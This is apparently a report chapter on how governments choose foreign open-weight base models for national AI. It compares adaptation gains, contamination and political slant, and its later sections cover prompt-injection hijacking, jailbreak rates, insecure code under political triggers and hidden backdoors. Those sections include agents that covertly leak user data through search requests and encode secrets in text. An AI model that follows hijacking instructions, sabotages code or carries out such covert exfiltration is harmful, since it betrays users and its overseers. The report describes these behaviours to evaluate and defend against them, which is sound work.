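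After SEA-LION v1, Singapore stopped pretraining its own base model and built later releases on existing open-weight models. Its team has become good at switching base models, but those releases gave it no practice in pretraining from random weights, a skill Singapore would need if open-weight models were no longer free to download.

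## How much capability a foreign base supplies

Singapore's switches between base models have produced some of the best evidence on how much capability a base supplies. For the third version of SEA-LION, AI Singapore gave two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, nearly the same local training. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports both models' scores before and after that training.

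### One recipe, two bases

Each model was first trained on another 200 billion tokens, of which 55 percent were Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent code. It was then trained on about 16.8 million instructions with answers. AI Singapore tested the resulting models on its SEA-HELM benchmark. The scores below are for the core tasks, such as understanding, reasoning and generating text. "Before" means the finished model that Meta or Google had published.

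| Core tasks | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 51.5 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Vietnamese | 51.3 | 61.5 | 59.9 | 64.9 |
| Thai | 45.3 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Tamil | 15.4 | 43.6 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Mean of the four | 40.9 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 62.3 |

Llama gained 14.5 points and Gemma only four, but Llama still finished below Gemma's starting score. Choosing Gemma over Llama therefore raised scores on these tasks more than all of Singapore's work on Llama did, except in Vietnamese.

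The paper's own averages suggest the opposite, that the adapted Llama scores well above the original Gemma. With adaptation, they rise from 41.48 to 61.84 for Llama and from 55.33 to 69.35 for Gemma. But only Gemma's Tamil score starts below 55.33, so it is hard to see how its starting average could be that low, and the paper doesn't explain the weighting. Including the instruction-following scores and weighting the four languages equally narrows the original Gemma's lead over the adapted Llama to about 1.5 points.

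Much of Llama's 28-point gain in Tamil may have been ability that the base model already had but Meta's chat version did not show. The base model, before Meta trained it for conversation, scored 38.9 in Tamil, more than twice the chat version's score. The comparison is rough because testers usually prompt the two kinds of model differently.

Some of the local training relied on foreign models too. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B generated about five million of the instruction pairs, in Southeast Asian languages, so the smaller Llama was learning partly from Google's and Alibaba's larger models. AI Singapore also merged other models from the same family into each result. The two runs used different merges and starting points (an instruction-tuned Llama and a pretrained Gemma), so they provide a good but not perfectly controlled comparison of the two bases.

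Two other regional models in the same test, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, show how much a weak base model lowers performance. They averaged 42.7 and 36.5 on the core tasks, and Gemma scored higher than both without any regional training.

### Japan's Swallow models

The Swallow project, run by the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a national research institute, has adapted Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss to Japanese. Its early results show similar gains. Continued pretraining raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of Japanese tasks from 0.436 to 0.499, according to Swallow LLM, the project's site. Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* reports a gain of 5.8 points for Gemma 2 9B, to 0.558.

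The second comparison also included Qwen3-8B-Base, which the Swallow team had not adapted. It scored 0.551, slightly higher than a later Swallow version of Llama (0.543) and almost as high as the adapted Gemma. A laboratory that had spent months adapting an older base could have achieved nearly the same Japanese performance by waiting for a newer one.

In February 2026 Swallow LLM released versions of gpt-oss and Qwen3 on the same day and tested them with the same software. The figures come from its *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) and *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026).

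| Base model | Further pretraining | Gain in knowledge of Japan | Japanese average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 200 billion tokens | 4.6 points | 0.557 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 400 billion tokens | 13.0 points | 0.606 |
| Qwen3 32B | 200 billion tokens | 3.9 points | 0.609 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 400 billion tokens | 11.4 points | 0.642 |

The American models gained about three times as much knowledge of Japan as the Chinese ones, but they also had twice as much further pretraining and may have started with less knowledge, so the table can't show which base learns faster. After adaptation, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B were almost level.

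The team also tested Qwen3 8B after each stage of training. Knowledge of Japan and skill at translation came almost entirely from continued pretraining and hardly changed afterwards. Training on example dialogues then raised scores on exam questions and science, and reinforcement learning raised scores on the hardest maths, science and coding problems. A light fine-tune at the end is therefore unlikely to be enough if the imaginary health ministry wants its assistant to know local diseases and place names.

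Alibaba also made its own finished version of the same raw 8-billion-parameter model, so comparing the two directly tests the Japanese work. Swallow's version scored higher on every Japanese task except two, tying on one and losing on the other. It didn't beat Alibaba's on the English average. Some of the larger models also did worse in English. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss dropped 8.6 points on a graduate-level science test, and the team has not found out why.

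Training from scratch has become more competitive in Japan. Swallow's first models, built on Llama 2, scored 8 to 17 points higher than three models that Japanese developers had trained from scratch. More recently, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) reported that its 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 scored 7.54 on a Japanese conversation test judged by GPT-5.4, against 7.33 for gpt-oss-20b and 7.14 for Qwen3-8B. However, it is easier to make a model good at conversation than good at science. The Swallow team also finds that this kind of test no longer separates the best models well, because its own adapted gpt-oss scored higher than GPT-5.1.

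### When a weaker model is enough

The Swiss canton of Ticino needs to translate confidential documents between Italian, German, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Its translation tool used to run on Mistral's Mixtral. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) reports how the Swiss model Apertus compared with Meta's Llama Scout in tests by Artificialy, the local company that built the tool.

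| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 90 percent |
| Llama Scout | 91.4 percent |
| Apertus 70B | 92 percent |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning for translation | 94 percent |

These numbers are weak evidence. EPFL, which helped make Apertus, doesn't state what the percentages measure, how many texts Artificialy used or which languages they covered. Artificialy was also testing its own product. It published no score for a fine-tuned Llama, so the 94 percent shows how fine-tuning affected Apertus, not that Apertus is the better base. If the score were the share of 500 sentences translated acceptably, chance could move each result by about 2.5 points, which is too much to distinguish the three untuned models.

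That is still useful to the canton. As long as Apertus translated well enough, Ticino could choose it for its documented training data and run it in the canton's own data centre, even if another model translated better. About 100 employees were to try the tool first, and their complaints will be better evidence than the percentages. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, a person identified only as Binaghi calls the needs of Ticino's migration office "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths".

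*Swiss PII Detection* (2026), a small test on a personal blog, compared how well two models of the same size find personal data in text, another Swiss task on which Apertus did badly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.9 percent overall and Apertus 8B 73.4 percent. Apertus raised no false alarms but missed the personal data in about a third of the texts that contained any. A hospital that used it to remove patients' names before sharing records would leave many of them in. The low score may be due to the strict answer format the task requires. Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke, whose web agency tested Apertus for a Zurich city chatbot, call following instructions "a clear weak spot" of the first version.

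### Questions the base has already seen

Any of these scores can mislead if the test questions were in the base's training data. Suppose a share c of the questions was there, and the model gets a fraction m of those right but only s of the new ones. Its score is then

$$S = (1-c)\,s + c\,m$$

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 percent of the questions it has not seen before and 95 percent of those that were in its training data. If 30 percent of a test's questions were in the training data, the model scores 70.5 percent, and a ministry that chose it for the extra 10.5 points would not get that improvement on new questions. Translating the test into the local language doesn't remove the problem, because a model trained on the English questions and answers may still reproduce the answers in translation.

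Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly look for contamination by writing new questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's model-testing body, keeps a coding test called PortBench private for this purpose. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a well-known public coding test and by 19 on PortBench. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The wider gap doesn't prove contamination, because the two tests use different tasks, but it is a good reason to prefer the private result.

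### Gains that appear on only one family

A base can also make later training look better than it is. Reinforcement learning for maths usually works as follows. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program gives each answer a reward r, and training makes the better answers more likely. In the popular method GRPO, which Swallow also used, the weight on answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

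If the rewards are random, this weight averages zero for right and wrong answers alike, so the model should learn nothing about maths. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers worked nearly as well as rewarding correct ones. Llama and the fully open OLMo models usually gained little or nothing from random or wrong-answer rewards.

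*Spurious Rewards* attributes this result to a detail of the training method that reinforces whatever the model already does often. Even with no way to run code, this Qwen model often writes it to work through a problem, and it is more accurate when it does. Random rewards made it write code more often, so the training only brought out a skill the base model already had.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, also points to contamination. Given the first 60 percent of a question from the same maths test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so about 4 percent of the time. Qwen's rate fell to zero on questions published after its release. Training on newly generated arithmetic problems gave steady improvement only when the rewards were correct.

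A ministry benefits from a model's skill whatever brought it out, so these findings don't make Qwen a bad base. But a laboratory that develops a training method on Qwen can't assume it will work on Gemma, and may credit its own engineers with ability that Alibaba supplied. Running the same method on a second model family, with a random-reward run for comparison, would catch both mistakes.

### What K2 Think added to Qwen

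K2 Think, the Emirati reasoning model of September 2025, shows how hard it can be to credit the right party. Its developers reported that the model, built on Qwen 2.5, could match much larger ones on competition maths. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich answered with *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. (ETH Zurich is one of the universities behind Apertus, so it isn't a complete outsider to national AI.)

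The critics compared K2 Think's training data with the problems used to test it. The headline maths score was based on 263 problems, 173 of them from one set, and at least 87 of those 173 were also in the training data. The model had therefore already seen about a third of the problems behind that score. Around 22 percent of the coding problems were in the training data too.

The comparison with other models was also uneven. For each problem, a second model, which the developers did not name, wrote a plan. K2 Think then wrote three answers, and the system chose one. The competing models got one attempt and no plan. The same help would probably have improved their results too, so the comparison shows little about the Emirati training itself. A buyer may still reasonably care about the whole system, and the developers' technical report presents planning and selection as parts of it.

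Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is a fairer comparison because it also starts from Qwen 2.5 and has the same number of parameters as K2 Think. According to the ETH researchers, K2 Think scored below it once they removed the extra help. The Emirati team had still turned a general model into a capable reasoner, but the headline comparison wrongly implied that it had done this better than another company working from the same weights.

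### The gap in late 2026

How much capability a government gives up by limiting its choice of supplier depends on how far apart the suppliers' models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a closed, publicly available model reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, the leading Chinese and American open models were about three months apart, and both trailed Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

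Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary a good deal. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates an average lag of four months since January. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to a closed model from the previous December. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

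Some of the variation comes from method. CAISI combines its tests by estimating an ability a for each model and a difficulty d for each task, on a scale where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(a-d)/400}$$

and p is the chance that the model solves the task. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. School maths contests add little to such an estimate now, because GLM-5.2 and the closed models all score at least 95 percent on them, and most of the difference comes from harder tasks in software and hacking.

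The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public or private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The three-month figure for Kimi therefore probably understates its lag. It is unknown whether private tests would change the gap between Kimi and Ergo.

Europe is further behind, though nobody has measured its lag in the same way. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases since 2023, and the last European one is Mixtral, from December 2023. When Motif 3, the Korean start-up's model, came out, it had the best score outside the United States and China on a similar index, so every European model on that index scored lower.

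### The cost of excluding Chinese bases

By Raschka's measure, a government that refused Chinese models in December 2026 would have to accept an open model about three months behind in ability. A year earlier, the loss in ability would have been more visible. When CAISI (2025) compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the Chinese model scored higher on seven of eight tests, including a multilingual knowledge test (83.2 against 77.7) that matters to most national projects. The American model was much smaller, but OpenAI had not published a larger one. On 20 November 2026, eleven days before Amazon published Ergo's weights, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that the United States still had no open alternative competitive on both price and performance.

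But few national laboratories could adapt either leading model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so just holding the model in memory during training would take more than 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A laboratory with a few dozen chips has to choose among models of perhaps 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the evidence against excluding Chinese models is much weaker at that size.

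When a country chooses a base model, its language and the date of the decision can matter more than the models' general ranking. In Southeast Asia, the American model was ahead in 2025. Before adaptation, Gemma 2 9B averaged 58.4 on SEA-HELM's core tasks, against 47.1 for the slightly smaller Chinese model Qwen2.5 7B, and in Tamil it led by 52.3 to 21.0. Among newer models tested in Japanese, the Chinese model was ahead before adaptation, with Qwen3 8B scoring 0.551 and the larger Gemma 3 12B scoring 0.518. After adaptation to Japanese, Swallow's version of the American gpt-oss 20B came within 0.003 of its version of Qwen3 32B.

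A ban that also covered teacher models and synthetic text would be more disruptive. AI Singapore would have had to replace the Qwen-generated instructions used to train its Llama and Gemma models, even though both bases were American. It could have generated all the instructions with Gemma, but they would have been somewhat less varied.

Before the government decides which bases to permit, a laboratory can measure how much capability it would lose from an exclusion. It can write several hundred new questions in the local language, keep them private, and use them to test the best permitted base and the best excluded one, before and after a small trial of the planned training. The trial is important because giving two bases the same training can narrow the gap between them. In Singapore, it reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma from 17 points to seven.

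## Whether a base model's political slant and security weaknesses carry over

A ministry that picks a base model for its test scores also takes on the model's avoidance of certain subjects and its vulnerability to certain attacks. Local training can weaken these traits without removing them, and a developer can also introduce them by accident through a teacher model or a dataset. DeepSeek, for example, made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that this model refused every category of China-sensitive question in their test. The original Llama, an American model, refused none, so the refusals came from DeepSeek's training.

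### CAISI's tests of the original models

CAISI has measured both problems in unadapted Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The political test had 190 open-ended questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The political results by language and the first hijacking figure below come from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

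| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with misleading Communist Party narratives, in English | 5 percent (V3.1) | 2 to 3 percent |
| The same, in Chinese | 12 percent (V3.1) | 2 to 3 percent |
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37 percent (R1) | 4 percent |
| Answered malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94 percent (R1-0528) | 8 percent |

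The security gaps are much larger than the political ones. On average across all the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

Even the American rate is too high for an agent that reads a lot of hostile material. If each attack succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

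$$1-(1-q)^n$$

After ten attacks, that comes to about 34 percent at the American rate and 99 percent at R1's. The ministry in the clinic example could not safely let either agent send out patients' records without a further check.

In November 2025 CAISI ran a larger version of the political test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but with only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The questions had changed, so the 26 percent is not comparable with V3.1's 12 percent. If both built on Kimi, a Latin American project would therefore start with much less of this slant than a Taiwanese one. R1 may differ, since *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which its censorship persisted across languages.

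CAISI's questions are all about China. They can show whether a model repeats Beijing's claims, but not whether an American model favours Washington's.

### Country, laboratory or type of release

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to every other government, and the comparison is of limited use to them because three of the four American models were closed, so a national laboratory could not have built on them. It could have built on the fourth, gpt-oss, but NIST's headline figures do not separate that model from the closed ones. CAISI tested no European model in this evaluation or in those of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2, so there are no comparable figures for Mistral or Apertus.

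The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, are good evidence against blaming a model's vulnerability to hijacking on its country of origin. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and used whichever worked best in each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated system that continually generates new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones.

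Some of that remaining gap may come from how companies deploy closed models. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' extra filters and the open models without any, which is how they would run on a ministry's server before the ministry added its own.

Age also explains part of the 2025 gap, since R1 came out that January, months before GPT-5. But V3.1 came out in the same month as GPT-5, and Daily Security Review reports that it produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, compared with none for the leading American model.

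That leaves differences between laboratories. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company released two months after V4 Pro, was moderately robust to public jailbreaks in CAISI's tests. However, it refused none of ten tasks that asked an agent to develop software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The contrast between the two developers' models suggests that a developer's effort matters a good deal, although the two teams used different attacks and neither measured what the laboratories spend on safety.

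Nationality explains political slant better, because of China's content controls, but the slant also varies widely between models from the same company. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13 percent of them. Using only prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the difference between the two models, but the gap is still very large.

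Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Alibaba had also fixed many of Qwen2.5's jailbreak problems in Qwen3. A national developer that upgraded from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 could therefore get a model that was more secure but also more politically slanted.

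### Political wording and insecure code

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code for 50 tasks, such as connecting to a database or encrypting data. Most of the instructions also mentioned an irrelevant detail about the customer, for instance that it was a financial institution based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, which produced 30,250 answers per model. It ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have influenced the results.

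R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with no added detail in the prompt, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

The Tibet figure alone is fairly weak evidence. It rests on 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline does too, the standard error of the difference is roughly

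$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

The observed difference is a little over twice that. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance would produce three or four differences of this size. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Judging by its list of wordings, CrowdStrike combined each political phrase with 12 kinds of customer, which gives about 3,000 answers per phrase. It reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

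Another model graded the answers. It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded. If its mistakes were random, they would make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

CrowdStrike also gave the same prompts to two Western open models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. They almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused in 45 percent of cases. R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a whole web application for a Uyghur community group. R1 built one that worked but let anybody open the administrator's panel and see users' data. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

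CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly in general. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this explanation.

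The effect also appeared in the Llama-based model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it was often more extreme there. A developer who starts with an American base model could therefore still introduce the problem by training it on R1's answers.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from such worries, but the weights are public, so others can repeat the test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists a price of $3.48 per million output tokens for that newer model. At that price, 30,250 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $530, so a national laboratory could afford to run the test on its own derived model, using the names of local minorities and disputed places.

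### Taking the censorship out

R1 often has the information that its answers leave out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the topic's keywords. Removing the censorship therefore mostly means getting R1 to include information it already has, which should need much less training than teaching it the facts.

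The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to remove its censorship. According to eWeek, experts listed about 300 sensitive topics, and the company collected prompts that would trigger censored answers and trained the model to answer them. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. The retrained model, R1 1776, discussed possible Chinese retaliation against American companies. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and other models graded whether the answers were evasive.

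Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for forbidden topics, because a fixed list of questions can only find censorship that its writers thought of. The program writes the opening words of the model's reasoning so that the model goes on to list subjects it should avoid. For each new subject, the program has the model write six requests and try to answer them. If the model refuses at least half, the subject counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for the next search. On Tulu 3, an open model with published safety data, the program found 31 of the 36 topics that its developers had trained it to refuse. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics worked almost as well on Tulu 3, but revealed none of the China-sensitive topics in DeepSeek's model.

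The program found no such censorship in the full-precision version of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model. In a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, it found ten groups of topics that were forbidden again, and the copy refused to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving customers the compressed one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

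Rounding is one possible cause. Compression stores each weight w as a multiple of some step s:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.5, an 8-bit step is about 0.004. If the retraining had moved a weight by 0.001, the stored value would change only about a quarter of the time, and then by a full step of 0.004, which is too much. Across millions of weights, the correction would survive on average, but with a lot of noise, which might be enough to bring back the old refusals.

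This matters for national models because governments often want versions that fit on cheap hardware. The 4-bit SEA-LION for laptops uses much coarser rounding than Perplexity's 8-bit version. A laboratory has to repeat its political and security tests on the exact file that the clinics will use.

Other teams have altered R1 in different ways. Microsoft published a retrained version in 2025. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work that edited or removed the weights most associated with censorship, after which the model answered sensitive questions and kept most of its test performance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both R1 and Qwen3 that is associated with agreement with the Chinese government, and presents a test of 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how the pattern affects their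 answers. If a few such patterns account for most of the slant, developers could eventually adjust them directly.

A model modified to stop refusing political questions may still give slanted answers. Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* reports that even "uncensored" versions of R1 repeated the claim that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A test that counts only refusals would score that answer as a success.

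### National and commercial models built on Chinese bases

The China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, later tested Chinese models and their derivatives from ten companies, with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Colville and colleagues found that none was completely free of Chinese state messaging.

One of the derivatives was a Japanese adaptation of Qwen2.5 by ABEJA, a Japanese company that has received 100 million yen in grants from the economy ministry to develop AI models. Asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. In one answer it said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. When the testers used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku islands, it acknowledged Japan's control, but when they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu,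 it called the islands Chinese territory since ancient times. A basic jailbreak that worked on Qwen2.5 also worked on ABEJA's model.

Here the slant, the security weakness and even the maker's name had all survived the Japanese training.

NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3. When testers asked it in English about Taiwan's history as "its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Colville and colleagues think the typo made the model fall back on DeepSeek's training. That is possible, but they asked each question no more than three times, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance. NurAI's slant may also have sources other than V3, since DeepSeek's engineers helped to build NurAI and Malaysia's government follows a one-China policy.

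The testers also found that the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4 repeated propaganda in some languages but not in others. They link to the 8-bit file, so compression might have contributed to this, although they say they compared compressed models with other copies.

This study is useful evidence that slant can survive adaptation, but it is qualitative and all its models had links to China, so it can't show how often slant survives or how strong it is. Putting the same questions to national models built on Llama or Gemma would show how much of this messaging comes from the Chinese base and how much from ordinary web text. Testing each base model before and after local training, as AI Singapore does for language skills, would also help.

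Some of the slant came from the organizations that adapted the base models. A government can use local training to remove Beijing's censorship or to add its own. K2 Think, the Emirati model built on Qwen 2.5, gave the facts when asked in English about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen. In Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and repeated the government's denials. Indian companies' versions of DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

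### When the slant comes from the training data

A model built on an American base can still pick up a political slant from mainland Chinese data, as Taiwan found in 2023. The CKIP group at Academia Sinica, the national research academy, adapted Llama 2 using instruction data from mainland China. The resulting model gave Beijing's answers to basic questions about the country, including the date of its national day, and the academy soon withdrew it. TAIDE, the government's own project, also started from Llama 2, so officials could not have told the two models apart by looking only at the base.

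The CKIP group could have found the problem by reading its training data. In 2025 researchers described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data that would not reveal it to a reader. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

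The 2025 researchers found that this happened mainly when teacher and student shared a base. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from weights θ and further training has moved the teacher to θ + δ. The student now learns to copy the teacher's outputs. If J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the gap between teacher and student is about Jδ. One small training step of size η, using squared error, moves the student by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

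$$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\,\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, δ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails. The calculation also doesn't show that the student will move far enough to behave differently. It fits the cat experiment only loosely, because the teacher's trait in that experiment came from a prompt.

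Later work found the effect to be fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r sets how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one experiment, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 percent of the time before training. Afterwards it did so 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 percent with an empty one.

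OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably in the original study, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to say whether the 2026 explanation applies to them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student model sometimes picks up a related trait rather than the teacher's own, which would make the problem harder to test for.

Small national projects have the most reason to check, because they are more likely to use LoRA, which needs less memory, and may well generate training data with a finished model from the same family as their base. Using a different system prompt offers little protection, since a developer would normally train and deploy its assistant with the same one. Training all the weights, or generating the data with a model from another family, is a better precaution.

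SEA-LION v4.5 is at less risk of subliminal learning because its teacher was far larger than the student, so the two can't have started from the same weights. But distillation can also pass on a political slant directly. When the training text mentions Taiwan or Xinjiang, the student learns to favor the same words as the teacher, which, like the base model, came from Alibaba. Using local text could change which subjects came up, but the student would still learn the teacher's word choices.

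## Whether a hidden backdoor could survive local training and escape detection

A tester can find political slant by asking about Taiwan or Tibet. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a model with two sets of behaviour:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

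Here x is the input, y the output and T the trigger. A ministry that tests the model will normally see only the baseline behaviour.

### Who could plant one, and for what

The laboratory that trains a model could plant a backdoor most easily, since it controls the data and the training. A government could order the laboratory to do it, or recruit one of its engineers. An outsider has less control but needs nobody's cooperation, because anyone can publish poisoned text on the web and wait for laboratories to collect it. Choosing an ally's model gives some protection against a hostile laboratory or government, but little against an outsider, whose text could end up in Gemma as easily as in Qwen.

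The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that writes software could insert a security hole for the attacker to use later, even if the model has no internet connection, and the ministry's own programmers would install it. An agent could leak data directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on agents built on Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI models. When the trigger appeared, the agents looked up a user's details in memory and hid them in an outgoing search request. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, but the attack needs an agent that can both read the records and contact the attacker's server. Blocking unknown addresses would stop it. The paper also cites models that hid a 32-bit secret in ordinary-looking text with 87 percent accuracy. Such a secret could get past a network block if the ministry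 published the text, though 32 bits holds only about four letters.

An attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't need to contact the model again after its release. If the trigger is a date, it arrives by itself. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing a company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's computers. If an agent reads email or the web, the attacker can also put the trigger in a message or page that the agent will read. For a clinic assistant on a sealed server, the trigger could come only from its own users, documents or clock.

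### The Sleeper Agents experiment

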